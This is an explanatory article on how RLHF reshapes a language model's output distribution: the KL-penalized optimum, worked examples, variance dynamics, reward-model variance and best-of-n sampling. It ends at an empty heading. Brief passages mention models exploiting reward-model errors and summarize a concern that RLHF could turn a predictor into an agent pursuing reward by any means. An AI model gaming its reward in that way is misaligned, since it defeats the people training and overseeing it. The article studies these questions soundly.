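# How RLHF Shifts a Language Model's Outputs: Typical Quality, Variety and the Limits of the Shift

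## How a language model's answers form a distribution, and what RLHF does to it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF became widely known in 2022 with OpenAI's ChatGPT, and most leading chat assistants since then have been trained with it or a similar method.

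RLHF starts from a model that already produces good answers some of the time. A base model, which has been pretrained on text but not yet trained to act as an assistant, only continues the text it is given. If someone samples twenty continuations of "What is the capital of France?", some will name Paris, others may name Paris and then ramble or get a fact wrong, and some won't answer at all. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a base model that continues with "What is the capital of Germany?", a reasonable guess for a page that opens with a quiz question. The book also prints a real sample from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The continuation correctly begins with George W. Bush, then runs on through the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and plant breeders' rights.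 Fortune (2022) reported the same behavior in GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of the time, which might well respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with similar phrases instead of an explanation.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) had the base version of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, answer each of 500 grade-school math problems sixteen times. On average, about 8.5 of the sixteen answers were correct, compared with about 15 for the finished versions of the same model.

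Behind such samples lies a probability distribution. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), the software draws a token according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the new token added to the text. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

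A model's output distribution for a prompt is the set of probabilities of every answer it could give. People loosely call a single sample from this distribution "the model's answer." There are too many possible answers to list, but repeated sampling gives a rough picture of the distribution.

Temperature is a setting that changes how tokens are sampled without changing the model. It raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), so the same prompt gives the same answer every time. Lowering the temperature is therefore an easy way to make a model consistent, but it favors likely tokens whether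 or not they lead to a useful answer. If a base model's most likely continuation is another quiz question, greedy decoding will produce that question every time. RLHF changes the model's own probabilities, using people's judgments of the answers.

### The training pipeline

Pretraining, the first stage, adjusts the model's parameters to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Nearly all of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) traced GPT-3's failings partly to this objective, because predicting the next word of internet text differs from safely doing what a user wants.

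Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example answers. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the text now consists of requests followed by good answers, with special markers between the speakers. Only the answer's tokens count toward the loss. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the standard recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper behind the InstructGPT models. They used about 13,000 prompts for this step, with example answers written by hired labelers. In a small exercise from Lambert, a base model with 1 billion parameters at first rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and stops. SFT can mostly remove the quiz-question problem before RLHF begins.

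The next step is to collect comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues asked a team of about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so 33,000 prompts produced many more comparisons than prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the training signal is noisy.

A reward model turns the comparisons into a score. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise contests, links the scores to people's choices:

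$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, a labeler is equally likely to pick either one. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the labeler picks the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all the pairs, where $y_c$ is the answer the labeler chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected. A pair has a large effect on training when the reward model scores it in the wrong order, and a small effect when the chosen answer already scores much higher.

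Only differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a reward of 4 is neither good nor bad in itself, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. The score also estimates how often people would pick an answer, which is related to the answer's quality but not the same. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the labelers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time.

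Reinforcement learning is the last step. The model writes an answer to a fresh prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO, for InstructGPT) adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less. InstructGPT went through this with 31,000 prompts and no human-written answers. The objective has two parts:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

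Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the SFT model from which this step starts. The KL divergence measures how far the output distribution has moved away from it:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the new model, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. If training eliminates answers that held half of the reference model's probability and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it keeps only answers that held a sixteenth of the probability and makes each sixteen times more probable, the divergence is about 2.8 nats. The objective subtracts $\beta$ from the reward for each nat, so a smaller $\beta$ allows a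 larger shift. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because a model optimized too strongly for reward starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The optimal distribution under this objective is the reference model's distribution reweighted by reward, so in theory RLHF redistributes probability among answers that the model could already give.

Two methods related to RLHF are relevant to the evidence. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains directly on the preference pairs to raise the chosen answer's probability, relative to the reference model, above the rejected answer's. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the reinforcement learning but uses a checker to score answers, for example with 1 if the final number is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.

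Much of the recent evidence comes from these related methods. Everything after pretraining is usually called post-training, and Lambert describes RLHF as now just one part of it, but people still use "RLHF" for the whole. For example, *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) looks for the loss of variety "widely attributed to RLHF" in OLMo 2, whose released stages are a base model, an SFT model, a DPO model and an RLVR model. Olmo 3 follows the same sequence, and some of the preference pairs for its Instruct version came from a GPT model's judgments rather than from people. DPO results are fairly good evidence about RLHF because the two methods share an objective, although DPO typically learns from a fixed set of pairs while RLHF keeps sampling from the model during training. RLVR results are weaker evidence because the reward is correctness, and in Olmo 3 that stage has no KL penalty.

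### Four meanings of "consistent"

People often say that RLHF makes a model more consistent. This can mean that the average answer is better, that very bad answers are rarer (a thinner bad tail), that quality varies less from one sample to the next (lower quality variance), or that the answers are more alike in content. Any of these can happen without the others. Here are two invented sets of six answers to the prompt "Suggest a quick dinner using eggs", each scored out of 10 for quality.

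| Before training | Score | After training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakshuka | 8 | Shakshuka | 8 |
| "Suggest a quick dinner using chicken." | 1 | Potato frittata | 8 |
| Spinach omelette | 8 | Spinach omelette | 8 |
| Boil the eggs for an hour | 2 | Carbonara | 8 |
| Egg fried rice | 9 | Egg fried rice | 9 |
| "Eggs are a popular food." | 2 | Egg curry | 7 |

The average rises from 5 to 8, and the standard deviation of the scores (the square root of the variance) falls from about 3.4 to about 0.6. The list after training still has six different dinners, and all six are now usable, up from three. Training has therefore removed most of the variance in quality without reducing the number of different answers. A model that replied "spinach omelette" six times would also average 8, with no variance in quality, but it would be much less useful to someone who wanted ideas.

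The bad tail also needs separate attention, because variance can be low even when a rare answer is dangerous. A model that scores 8 on 999 answers out of 1,000 and 0 on the remaining one has a standard deviation of about 0.25, lower than that of the six good dinners, yet the single failure could be dangerous advice. Variance also falls when training removes brilliant answers, just as it does when training removes terrible ones.

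When answers are either right or wrong, the model's success rate determines the variance in quality. If the model succeeds on a question with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is greatest when $p$ is one half and falls to zero when the model always succeeds or always fails.

### Measuring success and variety

For questions that a checker can mark, pass@1 is the chance that one try succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ tries does. With independent tries and a success rate of $p$ on a given question, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$, so a model that succeeds one time in ten has about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in sixteen tries. Pass@1 describes what an ordinary user sees, while pass@k comes closer to measuring whether the model can produce a good answer at all. In the tests by Karouzos and colleagues, base Olmo 3 solved 56% of the grade-school problems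 with one greedy try, while every version of the model, including the base, solved between 94% and 97% of them within sixteen samples. If the base model had a roughly even chance on every problem, sixteen tries would almost never fail, so the average includes a few problems on which it rarely or never succeeds.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the model's own answers. It is zero if one answer has all the probability, and $\log 8$, about 2.1 nats, if eight answers are equally likely. Entropy counts "Paris." and "It's Paris." as two different answers, so it can be high even when a reader would see no variety.

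Embedding-based diversity is meant to measure how much answers differ in content. A separate model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The measure is the average distance between pairs of answers, which ranges from near 0 when they all say much the same thing to near 1 when they have little in common. The Vendi Score expresses the same information as an effective number of different answers, from 1 to 16 for sixteen samples. Different measures can disagree about whether diversity rose or fell. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that the phrasing of the Think version of Olmo 3, which writes out reasoning before it answers, became more varied while its stories became more alike. Its score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on a measure of varied word sequences and fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on embedding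 distance.

These measures don't distinguish good answers from bad ones. The stray request for a chicken dinner adds variety to the left-hand list above, so removing it would lower the measured diversity. Where a checker exists, Karouzos and colleagues also compute diversity among the correct answers alone, which separates the loss of errors from a narrowing of the good answers. Stories and advice have no such checker, so separating the two depends on someone's judgment of quality.

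RLHF may not be the only reason that an assistant's typical answer is good. OpenAI suggested in 2022 that its training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. But that training included both SFT and RLHF, so this doesn't show which was responsible. Lambert credits SFT with giving the model the habit of answering, and RLHF with making the answers reliable, warm and engaging. He also expects the idea of unlocking to fit light post-training best, and to fit the newest models less well, since reinforcement learning takes a growing share of their compute. RLHF would reduce variety if the training that removes bad answers, such as boiling eggs for an hour, also removed good but less common ones, such as shakshuka.

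## What the training objective asks for: reweighting the model's own answers

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective of average reward minus $\beta$ times KL divergence is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The notation leaves out the prompt, which stays fixed. The distribution $\pi$ that maximizes $J$ can be found exactly by multiplying each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. As $\beta$ shrinks, the average reward rises unless every answer has the same reward. The variance of the reward may also rise at first.

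### Deriving the best distribution

Start by putting both sums under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This is almost a KL divergence, but the quantities $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ don't generally sum to one, so they aren't probabilities. Dividing each of them by their total, $Z$, makes them a distribution:

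$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

Replacing the denominator inside the logarithm with $Z\,\pi^*(y)$ gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$Z$ depends on the reference model, the rewards and $\beta$, but not on $\pi$, so training can only change the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Therefore $\pi^*$ is the unique best distribution, and any other distribution scores lower on the objective by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

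*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result with calculus, and one step helps explain the exponential. At the optimum, $r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$ has the same value for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would raise the objective. Because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the ratio $\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$, each additional unit of reward multiplies that ratio by the same factor.

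The formula is easiest to use as a comparison between two answers, because $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} \; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

When the reward is a Bradley-Terry score, $e^{r(a)-r(b)}$ is the odds that a labeler prefers $a$ to $b$. Suppose labelers would choose $a$ three times out of four, which is odds of 3 to 1. The optimum then triples the probability of $a$ relative to $b$ at $\beta = 1$, and multiplies it by nine at $\beta = 0.5$. If $b$ started out a hundred times as common as $a$, it is still more common in both cases, even though most labelers prefer $a$. The reference model's relative probabilities therefore still affect the trained model's, and two answers with equal rewards keep exactly the ratio they had.

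Only the size of the reward gap relative to $\beta$ matters. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten, so a value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

### The formula as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as learning from evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by its likelihood, which is how probable it makes the evidence, then rescales. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ stands in for the likelihood, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior.

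The match is exact in one of their examples. Let the reward be the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and let $\beta = 1$. Then $e^{r(y)}$ is that probability. A text that is 90% likely to be inoffensive keeps 0.9 of its weight, and one that is 10% likely keeps 0.1. After rescaling, $\pi^*$ is the original model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. A reward model trained on comparisons doesn't give such a probability, because only the differences between its scores have meaning. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) therefore calls the result a generalized Bayes update and the exponential a "pseudo-likelihood."

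The Bayesian reading also explains why the penalty is needed. Without it, the objective is the average reward, and any probability on an answer below the maximum lowers that average, so the optimum puts all the probability on the top-scoring answer, or on several answers if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text. The cause is the objective itself, which does not reward keeping a range of answers. As signs of collapse, they cite less fluent and less varied text in work on translation, summarization, story generation and computer code.

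They also argue that RLHF works more because it moves the model toward a target distribution than because it maximizes reward. Maximizing reward alone leads to degenerate text, while other methods that move a model toward a target distribution work well without reinforcement learning. The first point applies to the end point of unlimited training. A short run with no penalty can stop long before collapse, and how far the model moves then depends on the length of training and the size of its steps rather than on $\beta$.

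### A worked example

Suppose a reference model's answers to a prompt fall into three classes. Half are bad (reward 0), 40% are mediocre (reward 1) and 10% are good (reward 2). At $\beta = 1$ the formula multiplies these shares by $e^0 = 1$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^2 \approx 7.39$. This gives 0.50, 1.09 and 0.74, which add up to $Z \approx 2.33$. Dividing by this total gives new shares of 21%, 47% and 32%. The rest of the table comes from the same steps with smaller values of $\beta$.

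| | Bad | Mediocre | Good | Mean reward | Reward variance | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 21% | 47% | 32% | 1.10 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 6% | 33% | 61% | 1.56 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 0.2% | 7% | 93% | 1.93 | 0.07 | 1.95 |

At $\beta = 1$ the average answer is much better than the reference model's and bad answers are less than half as common, but quality varies more from one sample to the next. The reference model was fairly predictable because nine of its ten answers were bad or mediocre, while the new distribution has a substantial share of every class. Most answers are good only when the shift is stronger.

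The optimum at $\beta = 1$ still gives a bad answer one time in five because removing the bad answers would increase the KL penalty by more than it would raise the mean reward. A model that gave only good answers, in their original proportions, would have a mean reward of 2 and a KL divergence of $\log 10$, or about 2.30 nats. Its value under the objective would be $2 - 2.30 = -0.30$, which is lower than the untrained reference model's value of 0.60. The optimum reaches 0.84. At $\beta = 0.25$ the penalty for the same divergence is only 0.58, and the all-good model comes very close to the optimum.

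### Why variance can rise first

The pattern in the table follows from a general rule. Let $\eta = 1/\beta$ stand for the strength of the shift, and let $\mu$ be the mean reward at that strength. Differentiating the formula for $\pi^*$ gives the rate at which each answer's probability changes:

$$\frac{d\pi^*(y)}{d\eta} = \pi^*(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mu\big)$$

An answer gains probability while its reward is above the current average and loses it when its reward is below. In the example, mediocre answers have a reward of 1 and the average starts at 0.60, so their share grows at first, then shrinks once the average passes 1.

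Multiplying this rate by the reward and adding up over all answers gives the rate of change of the mean:

$$\frac{d\mu}{d\eta} = \sum_y \pi^*(y)\, r(y)\,\big(r(y)-\mu\big) = \mathrm{Var}(r)$$

As the shift gets stronger, the mean reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward. A variance can't be negative, so a stronger shift never lowers the mean. Improvement slows as the answers become more alike in quality. Going from $\beta = 1$ to $\beta = 0.5$ adds one unit of strength and raises the mean by 0.45. The next step in the table adds two units and raises it by only 0.37.

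Differentiating once more gives the rate of change of the variance:

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{Var}(r)}{d\eta} = \sum_y \pi^*(y)\,\big(r(y)-\mu\big)^3$$

The sum on the right is the third central moment, which measures lopsidedness. Cubing makes large deviations count heavily and preserves their sign. The sum is positive and the variance grows when a few answers are far better than the rest, while the sum is negative and the variance shrinks when most answers are good and a few are far worse. In the example, the sum is about $+0.19$ for the reference model, nearly all of it from the rare good answers, and about $-0.21$ at $\beta = 0.5$.

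The variance peaks at 0.53 when $\beta \approx 1.24$, where bad and good answers each have a 26% share. At $\beta \approx 0.62$, the distribution is the mirror image of the original, with 10% bad, 40% mediocre and 50% good answers, and the variance is back to 0.44. Quality varies less than before training only if $\beta$ is below about 0.62.

With other starting points, the variance changes differently. When answers are either right or wrong, it peaks at a success rate of one half, so a model that succeeds 10% of the time becomes less predictable as it starts to improve, while one that starts at 70% becomes more predictable immediately. If the rewards are normally distributed, the third central moment is zero at every strength, so the whole distribution moves up by its variance divided by $\beta$ without narrowing. Real rewards usually have an upper limit, so the distribution must eventually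 narrow, but a moderate shift can raise the mean considerably while barely changing the spread. The reference model is usually an SFT model that already handles easy prompts well, so variance should fall early on those prompts and rise at first on hard ones.

*BRAT* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) checked the link between mean and variance on answers from real models. It used the formula to reweight 48 sampled answers to each of 128 problems, without any training. On grade-school math, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B gave answers with differing rewards on only 22 of the 128 problems. On the others, the measured variance was zero, so reweighting had no effect. Across the 22 problems, the mean reward rose by 0.10 at $\beta = 1$ and by 0.27 at $\beta = 0.25$, where the largest possible gain was 0.29. If the variance had stayed at its starting value, the gain at $\beta = 0.25$ would have been 0.47, which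 exceeds that limit. The calculation confirms the algebra and illustrates the size of the effect, but it doesn't show that a trained network would reach the same distribution.

The same rule partly explains a regularity that Korbak and colleagues listed as unexplained by their Bayesian account. Bai and colleagues had found in 2022 that the mean reward during RLHF grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that, as $\eta$ increases, the divergence of the optimum grows at a rate of $\eta$ times the variance of the reward. If that variance, $V$, barely changes, the gain in reward is about $\eta V$ and the divergence about $\eta^2 V/2$, so the gain is about $\sqrt{2V}$ times the square root of the divergence. This matches the observed relationship for small shifts, and for shifts of any size if rewards follow a bell curve.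 The explanation is only partial because a model partway through training need not lie on the path of optimal distributions.

### Impossible answers and rare ones

The formula multiplies existing probabilities, so an answer with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Any distribution that gave it some probability would have an infinite KL divergence from the reference model. People often claim on this basis that RLHF can only bring out what a model already has.

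The claim is weaker than it sounds. The last step of the network, called a softmax, turns its scores into token probabilities that are all positive, so every finite answer has some probability unless the software blocks certain tokens, as *The Invisible Leash* (2025) notes. Many correct answers are so improbable that nobody would ever see them in a practical number of samples. Training can make these answers common, even though they were already possible in the formal sense.

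Suppose an answer has a probability of one in a million and all the other answers have the same lower reward. By the formula, raising its probability to 50% requires multiplying its odds by about a million, which takes a reward gap of $13.8\,\beta$. At $\beta = 0.25$ the gap is about 3.5, which is entirely possible. It means that labelers would prefer the rare answer about 97% of the time. The resulting divergence is about 6.2 nats, more than three times that of the strongest shift in the table above.

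In practice, the harder part is finding the answer. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers it has sampled and scored, and this one would appear on average once in a million samples. Methods that skip training have the same problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates the optimum by sampling 8,192 answers per prompt from the reference model and reweighting them. More than 99% of such pools would not contain the one-in-a-million answer. Training a network can help, because rewarding a more common answer can also raise the probability of rarer ones that resemble it. The formula can't predict the size of this effect because it treats every answer as a separate item.

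### From the formula to an actual training run

The derivation allows $\pi$ to be any distribution, but a real model has a fixed number of parameters and may be unable to represent $\pi^*$ exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, under the same objective, the best model is then the one with the smallest divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ among those the network can represent.

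Training programs also tend to optimize something slightly different from the penalized objective. PPO, for example, limits how far each update can change the probabilities, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* describes such methods as approximations to that objective. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), developers often adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a chosen target. The worked example still applies in that case, but developers choose the value in the last column and adjust $\beta$ to reach it.

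The model also has to learn from a small number of samples. Zhou and colleagues measured how well a single update carries over to answers it wasn't based on. They used 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, with 64 answers to each. For each of three base models, they computed an update from 16 of the answers and compared the change it made to the answers' log-probabilities with the change the formula specifies. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns of change match in direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was between 0.59 and 0.71 on the 16 answers used for the update, but only about 0.07 on the other 48 answers to the same problems.

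A similarity of 0.07 is still well above what the team got after randomly shuffling the rewards, so the update did contain some general information about which answers are better. But most of the update fitted accidents of the 16 samples. Those accidents average out over many updates when the samples are fresh, while repeated passes over the same samples reinforce them. In one of the team's training runs, with four passes over each batch and no limit on how far probabilities could move, accuracy on a math test fell from 59% to 20% within four rounds. The rewards in these experiments came from checking correctness, as in RLVR, but RLHF also estimates its updates from small samples.

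The formula also defines a separate optimum for each prompt, but a single network serves all prompts, and most of what users type never appeared in training. The model's behavior on a new prompt depends on how the network generalizes, which the formula doesn't describe.

This leaves open whether a trained model actually works like a reweighted version of the original. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, use the name "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the idea that a model after RLHF still predicts text, but only the kind of text that earns high reward. They worry that training might instead turn the predictor into an agent that pursues reward by whatever means work. They suggest, for instance, that the model could come to make its own choices using the machinery it uses to predict goal-directed people. They call the conditioning hypothesis plausible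 but uncertain, and think a KL penalty makes it more likely to hold. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, similarly distinguishes the claim that RLHF amounts to conditioning "in the limit," which is all the algebra supports, from the stronger claim that actual trained models work this way.

### Why an accurate reward model can still make training slow

Since the mean reward rises at a rate equal to the variance, a reward model has to rank a model's answers correctly and also separate their scores by a clear margin. If a reward model gave the three classes in the worked example scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, it would rank every pair correctly, but at $\beta = 1$ the share of good answers would rise only from 10% to 10.1%. In theory, a smaller $\beta$ would fix this, since only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters.

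*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that low reward variance also slows training. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more or less probable according to how its reward compares with the average. If the likely answers score about the same, these adjustments are tiny, and the objective is nearly flat around the starting model. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start. Cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, which real training doesn't have.

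They tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, after fine-tuning it to follow instructions. A separate high-quality reward model stood in for human judgment, so they knew the "true" preference for every pair of answers. They trained five ordinary reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order. The sixth ranked every pair correctly, while the ordinary ones ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs correctly when tested on the language model's own answers. With all the models on a common scale, the sixth had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the ordinary ones.

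Training with the perfectly accurate reward model improved the true score significantly more slowly than training with the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes over the data, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true scores directly. After one pass, a reward model's variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in the true score, while its accuracy on the language model's own answers had a correlation of $-0.28$. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including one designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is no reason to prefer inaccurate reward models. Variance and accuracy together predicted improvement better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy mattered more as training went on, because the true score stopped improving sooner under an imperfect reward model and sometimes fell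 as the language model exploited the reward model's errors.

Variance depends on the language model as well as the reward model, because it is measured over the answers the language model is likely to give. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one language model's answers and nearly the same score to all of another's. When Razin and colleagues paired four publicly available reward models with several language models from the Pythia and Llama families, no single reward model produced the largest true improvement for all of them. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with every language model and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and those gains didn't carry over to the true score.

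## Picking the best of many answers, and training a model to give it first time

A developer with a reward model can improve a language model's answers without reinforcement learning. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model generates $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. The language model doesn't change, but each reply takes about $n$ times as much computation to generate. According to Lambert, the "Pro" tiers of chat services often use related techniques.

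In the three-class example, where 10% of the reference model's answers are good and 50% are bad, the best of sixteen answers is good 81% of the time. It is bad only when all sixteen are bad, which happens about once in 65,000 tries. These figures assume the reward model always ranks the three classes correctly.

| $n$ | Bad | Mediocre | Good | Mean reward | Reward variance | KL divergence (nats) | Upper bound on KL |
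|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 56% | 19% | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 6% | 59% | 34% | 1.28 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 43% | 57% | 1.57 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 0.002% | 19% | 81% | 1.81 | 0.15 | 1.57 | 1.84 |

The RLHF optimum at $\beta = 1$ raises the variance of the reward from 0.44 to 0.52. Best-of-2 leaves the variance almost unchanged, but larger $n$ reduces it, because selection removes bad answers quickly.

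### The rank of the winning answer

When no two answers have the same score, the effect of best-of-n on rank doesn't depend on the model or the prompt. Let an answer's quantile $q$ be the fraction of the model's own answers that score no higher. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ falls below $q$ only if all $n$ samples do, which has probability $q^n$. Setting this to one half gives the median:

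$$q_{\text{median}} = 0.5^{1/n}$$

The typical winner is at the 84th percentile of the original distribution for $n = 4$, the 96th for $n = 16$ and the 99th for $n = 100$, so most of the improvement in rank comes from the first few samples.

If no answers tie, the best of $n$ answers beats a fresh single sample with probability $n/(n+1)$, because each of the $n+1$ answers is equally likely to be the best. For $n = 16$ that is 94%. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that $n/(n+1)$ is an upper limit if a tie counts as half a win. In the three-class example, where ties are common, the figure is 90%. These win rates use the reward model's ranking. A person whose preferences differed from that ranking would pick the selected answer less often.

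### How far selection moves the distribution

Without ties, best-of-n makes an answer at quantile $q$ more probable by a factor of $nq^{n-1}$. With $n = 16$, the very best answers become sixteen times as probable and the median answer about 2,000 times less probable. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers. Their average $\log q$ is $-1/n$, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

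This comes to about 1.84 nats for $n = 16$, and only 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$.

Researchers treated this formula as exact for years. Beirami and colleagues show that it is an upper bound, because the derivation assumes that every sample is a different answer with its own rank. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with $n$.

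The formula is accurate when repeated answers are unlikely. If no single answer has probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is below 0.0005 nats for $n = 16$ samples and $\delta$ of one in a million. Long replies easily meet this condition, but short factual ones may not. When Beirami and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 9B IT prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already quite inaccurate at about twenty samples.

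Ties have the same effect as repeats. In the three-class example, the reward model gives every good answer the same score, so selection makes each of them at most ten times as probable, however large $n$ is. With ties broken at random, the true divergence for $n = 16$ is 1.57 nats. Published comparisons that rely on the formula therefore tend to overstate how far best-of-n moves from the reference model and make the method look slightly less efficient than it is.

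Beirami and colleagues also analyze a variant that keeps sampling until an answer passes a fixed score. In the example, accepting only good answers would take ten samples on average and give the all-good model considered earlier, with a divergence of 2.30 nats. They find that this variant raises the reward more for a given amount of computation, while best-of-n gives a better win rate for a given divergence. A fixed threshold is also harder to set, because reward scores are only meaningful relative to other answers to the same prompt.

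### Comparison with the RLHF optimum

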